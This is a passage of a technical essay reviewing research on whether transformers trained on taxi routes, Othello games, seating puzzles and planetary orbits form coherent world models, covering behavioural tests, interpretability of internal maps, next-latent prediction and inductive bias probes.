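To test a pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history and check whether the model accepts them all after the second. The pair fails if even one token in one continuation is unlikely after the second history. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail, so the random-walk model's score of 0.50 is compatible with fairly rare disagreements. The same model scored 1.00 when they checked only the first token of each continuation.

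The test's strictness doesn't explain the shortest-paths model's score. With only 10 continuations per pair, the score would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.46 if failures were spread thinly and evenly. It rose only to 0.14, so most of the failing pairs must disagree about many continuations.

The threshold matters more. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk model's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. Its distinction recall stayed close to 1 at the first three thresholds but fell to 0.11 at 0.0001%. At 0.01%, it had a distinction precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97, so its overall result there was much better than the one in the headline table, although Vafa and colleagues are strictly correct that no threshold makes any of the models coherent. The two models trained on shortest paths did badly on distinction at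 every threshold.

Beckmann and colleagues found a different weakness in the test. Very early in training, one of their models had a compression score of 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on real streets. A model can predict the same wrong continuations for two histories, so a compression score is informative only for a model that is already reasonably good at the task.

### Reconstructed maps and detours

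Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and processed them one at a time. Their algorithm added the real street when a turn was legal and otherwise invented one, choosing the street that allowed the most later turns, with limits on its length and on how many streets could leave an intersection. On the random-walk model's map, some streets run in a different direction from their label and some would have to pass over others. Even with these streets, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

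To check whether a model with a perfect map and a few slips could produce the same picture, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled a turn in a fifth of them, matching the share of this model's routes that were invalid. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This comparison is probably too easy, because a short false street between neighbouring intersections can account for one mislabelled turn. If a model loses track of the taxi's position, all of its later turns may fit a different part of the city, and the false street has to be longer. The maps therefore show that the errors aren't isolated slips, but not whether the model has a wrong map or uses a right one badly. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this model has the right map.

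Detours make the practical consequence easier to see. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with another legal turn and let the model continue. They chose the replacement at random or, in an adversarial version, chose the legal turn the model ranked lowest. A route to the destination always remained.

With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-paths model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, or to 66% when the detours were adversarial. Shortest paths in this dataset average about 39 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour. Roughly a third of routes also failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. With a 10% chance of adversarial detours, only 6% of routes were valid.

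The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns, and 51% of the time when the detours were adversarial. The model with the best compression and distinction scores was also the most robust to detours, which is some evidence that the tests measure something useful.

### Othello, and why varied data helps

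Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two Othello-GPT models of the same size. Li and colleagues had trained one on random legal games and the other on championship games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games completed at least 96% of its games legally at every rate of detours, even when half of all moves were detours. The championship model completed 66% of its games legally when 1% of moves were random detours, and 5% when 10% were. As with the probe results, the smaller number of championship games may explain part of the gap.

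One reason to expect varied data to help is that it includes more of the routes to each intersection. A shortest path never circles a block or doubles back, so a model trained on shortest paths sees only the most direct ways of reaching an intersection. It can predict these routes well with rules that fail on any other route. Random walks reach the same intersection in many ways, so a rule that works for only some of them lowers the model's accuracy during training.

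The second reason is that purposeful data makes illegal moves hard to distinguish from legal but bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity make this point about chess, where strong players avoid terrible moves almost as reliably as illegal ones. Shortest-path taxi routes are a more extreme case, because a taxi at a given intersection with a given destination nearly always takes the same turn. The other legal turns are therefore about as rare in the data as illegal ones. Random walks take every legal turn often and never take an illegal one.

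This also makes the tests somewhat unfair to models trained on purposeful data. A model that gives a pointless but legal turn a probability below 1% has predicted its training data correctly, but the test counts the turn as rejected. The compression test has a similar problem. The moves that led to an Othello position may reveal how good the players are, as Karvonen's skill probe showed for chess. A perfect predictor of human games should then give different probabilities after two histories that lead to the same board. Neither problem explains the detour results, since the championship model made illegal moves.

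The chess evidence for training on random data is mixed. Balogh and Jelasity used the adversarial detours from Vafa and colleagues as one way to provoke illegal moves. The attack succeeded in 95% of games against a model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on 500,000 random games, 84% with 2 million and 52% with 10 million, so more random games clearly helped. But an opponent that played random moves drew an illegal reply from the 10-million-game model 67% of the time, compared with 15% for a model trained on 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. Perhaps models trained on good play beat a random opponent quickly and so have fewer chances to make an illegal move.

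### Seating puzzles and the size of language models

The models so far were all trained from scratch on a single small world. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people, A, B and C, who sit in three seats and so have six possible arrangements. Each statement, such as "A is in seat 1", rules some of them out, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible.

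Different statements can lead to the same state. "A is in seat 2" leaves B and C in the outer seats, in either order, and so does "B is two seats away from C". A model should therefore give the same verdict on any further statement, such as "B is in seat 1", whichever of the two it has read. Each model read two such sets of statements, could reason in writing, and then judged whether each of five further statements was possible. It failed the pair if any verdict differed between the two sets. The tests also measured how often a model found the right seat when the statements allowed only one arrangement.

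| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 8B | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper reports its compression scores inconsistently. The main text gives every model a score of 40% or less, and an appendix gives a maximum of 0.35, but the table gives 0.53 for the largest Qwen model. The next-highest score is Mixtral's 0.35, so the researchers may have added the Qwen result after writing the text.

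GPT-4 solved every puzzle but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. As with the taxi routes, the scoring is strict. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged single statements correctly about 84% of the time would score 21%, and one that judged them correctly about 94% of the time would score 53%. GPT-4 was evidently much less reliable when several arrangements were still possible than when only one was left.

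Two pairs of models differ in size within the same family. From Llama-3 8B to 70B, distinction recall rose from 0.23 to 0.57, but the rise in compression from 0.18 to 0.25 was within the margin of error. From Qwen 1.5 72B to 110B, compression rose from 0.21 to 0.53, but distinction recall didn't improve. The larger model solved more puzzles in both families. Size therefore probably helped somewhat, but on a different test in each family, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4's compression score was also lower than GPT-3.5's.

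These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the seating puzzles on their successors. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts the two tests to a network's internals by counting the active neurons that two histories share. It reports that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the automaton on state-tracking problems. This result is more encouraging than that of the seating puzzles, but it comes from models built for the task.

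The closest test of recent general models is *Grid-Bench* (2026), in which models read a description of a small world and a series of events, then give the complete final state. All six models tested could repeat the initial state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct final state 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. These scores measure accuracy rather than agreement between histories. But every model sometimes gave a wrong state for the first part of a history and, in a separate query, a correct state for a longer part of the same history, and those two answers can't both describe the same world.

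## Having a correct map and using it reliably

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the Manhattan model trained on random walks to find out whether its map is wrong or it makes errors in using a correct one. They found an accurate map, and they attribute most of the illegal turns to errors about the taxi's position on it.

### Evidence for the map

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction, a list of 1,600 numbers that represents "the taxi is here". To read the position during a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

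To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one move south of its destination and should go north. The researchers subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for an intersection just west of the destination, from which the taxi should go east. In 200 such tests, the model's top prediction was the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It was right 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections, and never without an edit. In a larger test of 24,877 cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections.

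A correct map must also show which intersections the streets connect, and two tests checked for this. In the steering test, the researchers added an intersection's activation direction to otherwise averaged activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the intersection the street leads to, and for 93.3%, that intersection was among the top five. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict where a move would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for moves the taxi didn't make.

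The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker than for intersections. In a narrower model that the researchers tracked during training, the top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while the probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They conclude that steering can confirm that a model encodes streets but can't rule it out. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for streets in the narrower model comes mainly from a probe. The directions also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe might compute some of the neighbours from the coordinates.

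### Position and destination

The model seems to track the taxi's position by updating a recent position, much as the rule qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ) does, instead of adding up the whole route each time. When the researchers erased position information from the activations for all earlier moves, in rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping the last six positions brought this back to 91.7%. Erasing information about the earlier moves themselves had little effect.

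The position determines which turns are legal, but not which of them lead to the destination. The model chooses among them using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a separate part of the activations that encodes the destination's bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed roughly that way. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

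Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it shortened successful routes from 3.7 to 1.3 times the length of the shortest path. The model takes roundabout routes because it learned from random walks, so those routes aren't evidence that its map is wrong.

### How a correct map produces an illegal turn

The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a space with 1,600 dimensions, which has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. It stores the intersections in superposition, with overlapping directions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" with showing, in small networks, how a model can represent more features this way, but with interference between them. The Manhattan model packs its intersections more tightly than it has to. 244 dimensions contain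 90% of the variation between them, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°.

Because of the overlap, a signal for the right intersection also partly activates others. If the signal has strength s and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is c, the wrong intersection receives s × c. It becomes the most active one if noise adds more than the difference:

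noise needed = s × (1 − c)

The table applies this formula to strengths and cosines that Beckmann and colleagues measured. They use 509 as the healthy level in their repairs, and the other three strengths are medians for increasingly serious errors.

| Signal strength | Noise needed, cosine 0.65 | Cosine 0.38 | Cosine 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 178 | 316 | 468 |
| 360 | 126 | 223 | 331 |
| 244 | 85 | 151 | 224 |
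| 171 | 60 | 106 | 157 |

Noise on a single intersection is typically between 50 and 90, but with thousands of intersections, a few will get two or three times as much. When the signal is at full strength, that much noise can activate only an intersection with a very similar direction, but when the signal is at 171, it can activate an almost unrelated one. The observed errors lie on the table's diagonal from 126 to 157, which fits the idea that similar amounts of noise do more damage as the signal weakens.

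The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Training rides rarely get into this situation because their destinations are typically 9 moves away, compared with 32 for the routes used to reconstruct the model's map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the reconstruction test. Yet 57.4% of the test rides that left the real streets did so from such a state. Distance also has an effect on its own, since replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, without changing the route so far, weakened the signal in 87% of cases.

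Most of the model's errors about the taxi's position do no immediate harm, because the model has similar internal representations for intersections with the same legal moves. For example, it may confuse two intersections where the taxi can go north or east, apply the wrong one's rules, and still make a legal turn. It can often correct its position afterwards using the positions it stored for earlier moves. The confused intersections typically have exactly the same legal moves when the error is harmless, but share only a third of them when it leads to an illegal turn.

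Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by cause. They also measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell when they removed the noise from the part of the activations that encodes position.

| What went wrong | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction was most active | 25% | 80% |
| The right intersection was most active, but wrong ones still influenced the move | 24% | 90% |
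| A nearly unrelated intersection was most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop was active, along with unusually high noise | 16% | 74% |

Nearly all the rest were moves that the model considered very unlikely but that the random draw happened to pick.

### Strengthening the position signal

If the model has a correct map but tracks its position poorly, supplying its true position should help. After every move, the researchers added the direction representing the true intersection to the model's activations. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

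These results support their explanation better for some failures than for others. The edit prevented about two thirds of the rides that left the streets, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A stronger edit, or one at several layers, might prevent more. With this edit, many detour failures remain even though the model receives the correct position at each step. These include the 10.7% of detour rides in which the model made no illegal move but stopped at the wrong place.

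The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection with the same destination. The activations encoded the correct position after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. In those failures, the model started from the correct position and lost track of it during the continuation. To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The test therefore mostly measures how well this model handles long rides, not whether it represents two routes as ending at the same intersection.

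### Data, size and length of training

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the three original models and to two narrower ones from Teoh and colleagues. The last model in the table also learned to predict its own next activations. Width is the number of activations per token at each layer.

| Training routes | Layers × width | Training tokens | Intersections decoded | Streets (probe) | Rides on real streets | Detour success |
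|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | not reported | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 28.4 billion | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, predicting activations | 48 × 384 | 28.4 billion | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

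The kind of training data made by far the largest difference, as it did in the compression test. The wide model trained on noisy shortest paths has no map comparable to the other wide model's, but it does have a goal compass, with an error of 23.2°. A goal compass and approximate information about which turns are legal are evidently enough to predict purposeful routes well.

The 12.7% is compatible with the 91% probe accuracy that Vafa and colleagues reported for the shortest-paths model, because the decoding measure is stricter. It counts only intersections that the averages identify at least 90% of the time. In a separate experiment on this model, a trained probe identified the position correctly 92.3% of the time and the averages only 53.9%. The model's activations therefore contain more information about position than the table shows. But teleportation worked more than half the time for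 only 14.9% of this model's intersections, so the model seems to make little use of that information, at least along the directions the researchers tried.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a contrast similar to the Manhattan results in a much smaller world. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on four-by-four grids whose squares had new random names in every sequence. One model predicted the steps of random walks, and another produced shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every square. By layer 8, the random-walk model had combined the information it needed into a representation of position, and erasing the activations for earlier moves from that layer on didn't hurt its performance. The shortest-path model depended on those activations through all 12 layers. Further training with random walks as context helped it on larger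 grids but didn't remove this dependence. The two models also had different tasks, so the routes alone don't explain the difference.

The narrower random-walk model, with about 88 million parameters, has about as good a map as the wide one, which has 1.5 billion, but it loses its place less often, at 0.56% of steps compared with 1.52%. The narrow model also trained for longer, so this comparison doesn't show that smaller models navigate better. Teoh and colleagues chose six passes through the data because performance was still improving after one.

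Beckmann and colleagues retrained the narrow model and tested it during training, which allows a rough correction. After about 2.9 billion tokens, by my calculation from their batch size, the model kept 87.0% of rides on real streets and succeeded in 59.5% of detour tests.

The wide model's figures after 4.7 billion tokens were only slightly better, at 91.5% and 63.1%. After about 20 billion tokens, the narrow model reached 95.0% and 77.0%. The narrow model's lead probably comes mostly from longer training, and having 17 times as many parameters made little visible difference when the amount of data was similar. A wide model trained for six passes might still beat both. Teoh and colleagues report that adding layers helped substantially in this task but widening them hardly did, so "more parameters" may be too coarse a description of scale.

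The retrained model also shows the order in which abilities develop, at least in this one run. The table gives some of the stages.

| Training step | Complete set of legal moves correct | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 59.5% |
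| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 77.0% |

The model learned which turns are legal and roughly where the destination lies long before it could distinguish individual intersections. It apparently first grouped intersections with the same legal moves, then separated those within each group. Between steps 45,000 and 300,000, the decoding measure showed little change in the map, but detour success rose by 17.5 percentage points. Continued training can evidently make a model use its map more reliably after the map is almost complete.

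### Next-latent prediction

Ordinary next-token training doesn't require a transformer to keep the whole state in its latest activations, because attention can look up earlier tokens again whenever it needs them. Teoh and colleagues add a loss that creates this requirement. A small second network receives the model's final-layer activations hₜ and the next token, and has to predict the activations hₜ₊₁ that the model will have after reading that token:

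loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × (error in the predicted activations) + λ₂ × (difference in the token probabilities they produce)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the added terms. The target activations are held fixed when computing the added loss, so the model can't make them trivially easy to predict. The second network is not needed after training.

The walker's positions 2 and 3 show why this could help. The final activations could be identical at both positions without reducing next-token accuracy, but the legal moves differ after a step left. The second network receives only the current activations and the word "left", so it can predict the right result only if the activations distinguish 2 from 3. Teoh and colleagues prove that, in general, if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the activations contain everything about the history that matters for the future.

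The theorem guarantees that a model distinguishes different states, but not that it treats two routes to the same state alike, which is what the compression test measures. Activations that recorded the entire history would also satisfy the theorem. Any pressure to treat such routes alike has to come from the limited size of the networks and from how they learn.

In Teoh and colleagues' Manhattan tests, the method raised success under random detours from 85% to 95%, though training the model to predict several tokens ahead did equally well. They limited their tests to destinations at most 50 moves away, to avoid requiring longer plans than the training data contained, but this excludes many of the long rides in which models lose track of their location. Beckmann and colleagues measured a gain of only one percentage point using the original test code and adversarial detours. The benefit was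 clearer inside the network, where probes recovered 94.8% of streets instead of 81.9%, and the model lost track of its location in 0.24% of steps instead of 0.56%.

The method did better on some other small tasks. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8% when the model predicted one step ahead. Results for ordinary language were modest. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2% at best, and next-token prediction became slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more, but these results don't show it.

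### Does a map that is often misread count as coherent?

Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. This standard works for any model whose outputs researchers can sample, and it concerns what users experience. If a model directs a taxi down a street that doesn't exist, an accurate map in the model's activations doesn't help the passenger. That map would also be hard to use for Vafa and colleagues' purpose, which was to obtain a map of a city from taxi rides alone. Beckmann and colleagues could compute the average for each intersection only because they already had the real map and knew where each taxi was.

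In their paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues argue for looking inside the network instead. They point out that most disputes about world models are about how systems work and whether good performance will extend to new situations, and accuracy on a given test can't answer either question. Under their definition, a network can contain a world model that explains only part of its behaviour, or a "local" one that operates only in some situations. They suspect a local model is the most one can expect from a general-purpose system. The random-walk model fits the description of a local world model well, since its map reliably guides its moves in the kinds of rides it was trained on.

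General language models also sometimes fail to use a representation they have. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" when researchers can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task. They arranged unrelated words on a line or grid and gave four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a long walk from word to neighbouring word. The models' activations came to reflect the layout. When the walk was in the model's own reply, the models reliably continued with a neighbouring word. When the same walk was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer, they struggled to do this, although their activations represented the layout at least as well.

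After the walk, the researchers gave the model examples of a rule such as "go to the word two squares below" and asked it to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached about 40% accuracy at best on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so much of the difficulty lay in using the layout they had inferred. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better on lines but very poorly on grids. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations, so the results don't show whether the models lacked the layout or failed to use it.

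Coherence here covers both representations and answers. The random-walk model's representations are highly coherent, but its answers are only moderately so. The models trained on shortest paths do badly on both. When the two standards disagree, the mechanistic one, which looks at representations, is more useful for predicting what further training would do. A model that loses its place on long rides might improve with more long rides in its data, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest but didn't test. A model that never formed a map would be harder to improve, since even a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8.4 billion tokens of noisy shortest paths, didn't form one. The behavioural standard, which looks at answers, is the better guide to whether anyone should rely on the model as it is now.

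## What a model carries over to a new task: planetary orbits

The Manhattan model's map helps it predict turns, the job it was learned for. Applying what a model has learned to a different job is a harder test. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with forces, and his laws also covered cannonballs and tides. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

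### The inductive bias probe

When a model learns from a few examples, those examples alone don't determine its predictions for other inputs. Its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn. If a model has learned the states of a world, its predictions should depend on state even when the task is new.

For worlds with finitely many states, the inductive bias probe is the transfer test introduced with the walker, in which each state gets a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 labelled histories each, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each one. Many labellings would fit the same examples, so they didn't score accuracy. They counted how often two histories got the same guess. If m(x) is the guess for history x and φ(x) is its state, the two scores are:

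R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the model respects state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes states. Both average over pairs of histories and over datasets.

This example uses four histories of the walker on a line. "Right" and "right, right, left" end at position 2, and "right, right" and "right, stay, right" end at position 3. The table shows the scores of four ways of guessing, assuming that each group of histories the model treats alike gets a 0 or a 1 at random.

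| How the model guesses | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1 | 0.5 |
| By the last move | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| By the legal next moves | 1 | 0 |
| At random for each history | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect model gets only 0.5 for D-IB because two positions have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. The random guesser matches the perfect model on D-IB, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

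Unlike an ordinary probe, this test depends only on whether two states are equal, so the result is the same whether the researcher describes an Othello board as "black and white" or "mine and yours".

### Five architectures

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers, two older recurrent networks (a basic RNN and an LSTM) and two newer designs that also carry a running memory (Mamba and Mamba-2). After pretraining, every model's top prediction was always legal on the line and was legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives their rescaled scores, with an untrained network's scores in brackets.

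| Architecture | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

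These results are for a line with five positions. Shorter lines were easier. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), co-author Peter Chang calls the bias towards the true state "pretty good" with two or three positions. The transformer did worst on the line, perhaps because the other designs update a memory after each move, much as the walker's position changes.

The researchers write that all the models did worse on Othello than on the line. That is true of D-IB, but four of the five had a higher R-IB on Othello. The absolute scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The comparison with untrained networks is more informative, and the Othello transformer does poorly on it. Pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered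 its D-IB.

Yet pretraining did help on new tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the Othello models to predict which colour has more discs on the board, whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. Pretraining raised accuracy for every architecture on all three tasks, and raised the transformer's accuracy on the first from 75% to 96%.

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks. As evidence, they give correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB ÷ (1 − D-IB), but without signs. Recalculating the correlations from their published scores gives the same sizes (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, so models with better ratios tended to do worse. One cause is the untrained RNN, whose near-random guesses give it a D-IB of 0.99 and therefore a very large ratio. But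 the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained models. The ratio is evidently a poor predictor of transfer, at least in Othello, and low scores on the probe don't mean that a model has nothing useful to carry over.

### Merging states with the same legal moves

Next-token training rewards a model for identifying which moves are legal, so Vafa and colleagues suspected that models group together different states with the same legal next moves. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On the line, the transformer scored 0.63 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 for the others. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.62. The other four architectures also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both worlds.

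They also fine-tuned Mamba models to output the whole Othello board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. In those cases, the models had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

The merging is only partial, though. A model that distinguished states only by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs with the same legal moves, and no model scored near that. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) also found that transformers can keep such states distinct internally. In one random process, many of the 36 distinct states had the same best next-token prediction. The activations matched the arrangement of the states well (R² = 0.95, meaning the fit explained 95% of the variation), and the next-token predictions alone could not explain this.

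However, the distinctions were missing from the last layer's activations. One possible way to reconcile the findings is that fine-tuning on 100 examples may mostly reuse information from the last layers, which is organised around predicting the next token, even if earlier layers contain more.

### From orbits to forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so a bin is about 2 million kilometres wide.

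The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Since these are continuous, the researchers fine-tuned the model on small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle" given the state directly. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

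They then tried a quantity from physics. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the remaining force vectors poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to the oracle's predictions.

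Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is too strong, because the samples were five random draws of 1,000 test points from a single fine-tuned model, which computes only one function. The five formulas show that no simple law describes the model's predictions, so the search finds a different poor fit each time.

The task may also have been unfair. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so m₁ is hard to infer from the planet's positions. The researchers gave the model two true forces from each test orbit, which would let it work out the missing factor, but it would have to memorise a separate factor for every orbit. A second experiment largely avoids this problem by using pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both masses can be inferred from their motions. The search still returned a nonsensical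 law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the model had represented forces and that fine-tuning destroyed the representation. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the 109-million-parameter model without changing the model. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's force estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

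They trace the damage to the later layers, where speed and distance from the star became harder to read. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, so little in it required the model to keep more general knowledge. Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to know more than it did before. In a supernova simulation that none of the networks predicted well, probes of the unchanged networks reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the energy, but a fully fine-tuned network reached 0.71, presumably because it learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

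This weakens the claim that the orbit model never represented forces. It doesn't show that the model has Newton's law, since the probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average and the formula fitted to them contained a term besides 1/r². The practical problem also remains. If fine-tuning a model to predict force erases its knowledge of force, the model hasn't carried that knowledge over to the new task. The inductive bias probe measures the model and the fine-tuning procedure together, so a gentler procedure might give a better result.

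### What tokens did to the map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data was prepared. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is random before training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their untrained embeddings are as unrelated as those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from examples.

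The released orbit model had learned this only roughly. The best weighted sum of the embeddings matched the true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit according to the embeddings, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't place a planet accurately will also struggle to calculate its distance from the star, and therefore the force between them. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the model might store the coordinates in a non-linear way that this measure misses.

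To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on one-dimensional waves and varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V. The error in the map followed a simple law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−1.15), or about 0.45. Doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2^(1.33), or about 2.5. To keep the error constant, the data has to grow slightly faster than the number of bins, by a factor of 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2, for each doubling of the bins. With 100,000 tokens, the law gives an error of about 0.009 for 1,024 bins and 0.0006 for 128.

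Widening the embeddings helped only up to about 8 numbers per token. With 7,000 bins, increasing the width from 32 to 768 made little difference and may have made the map worse.

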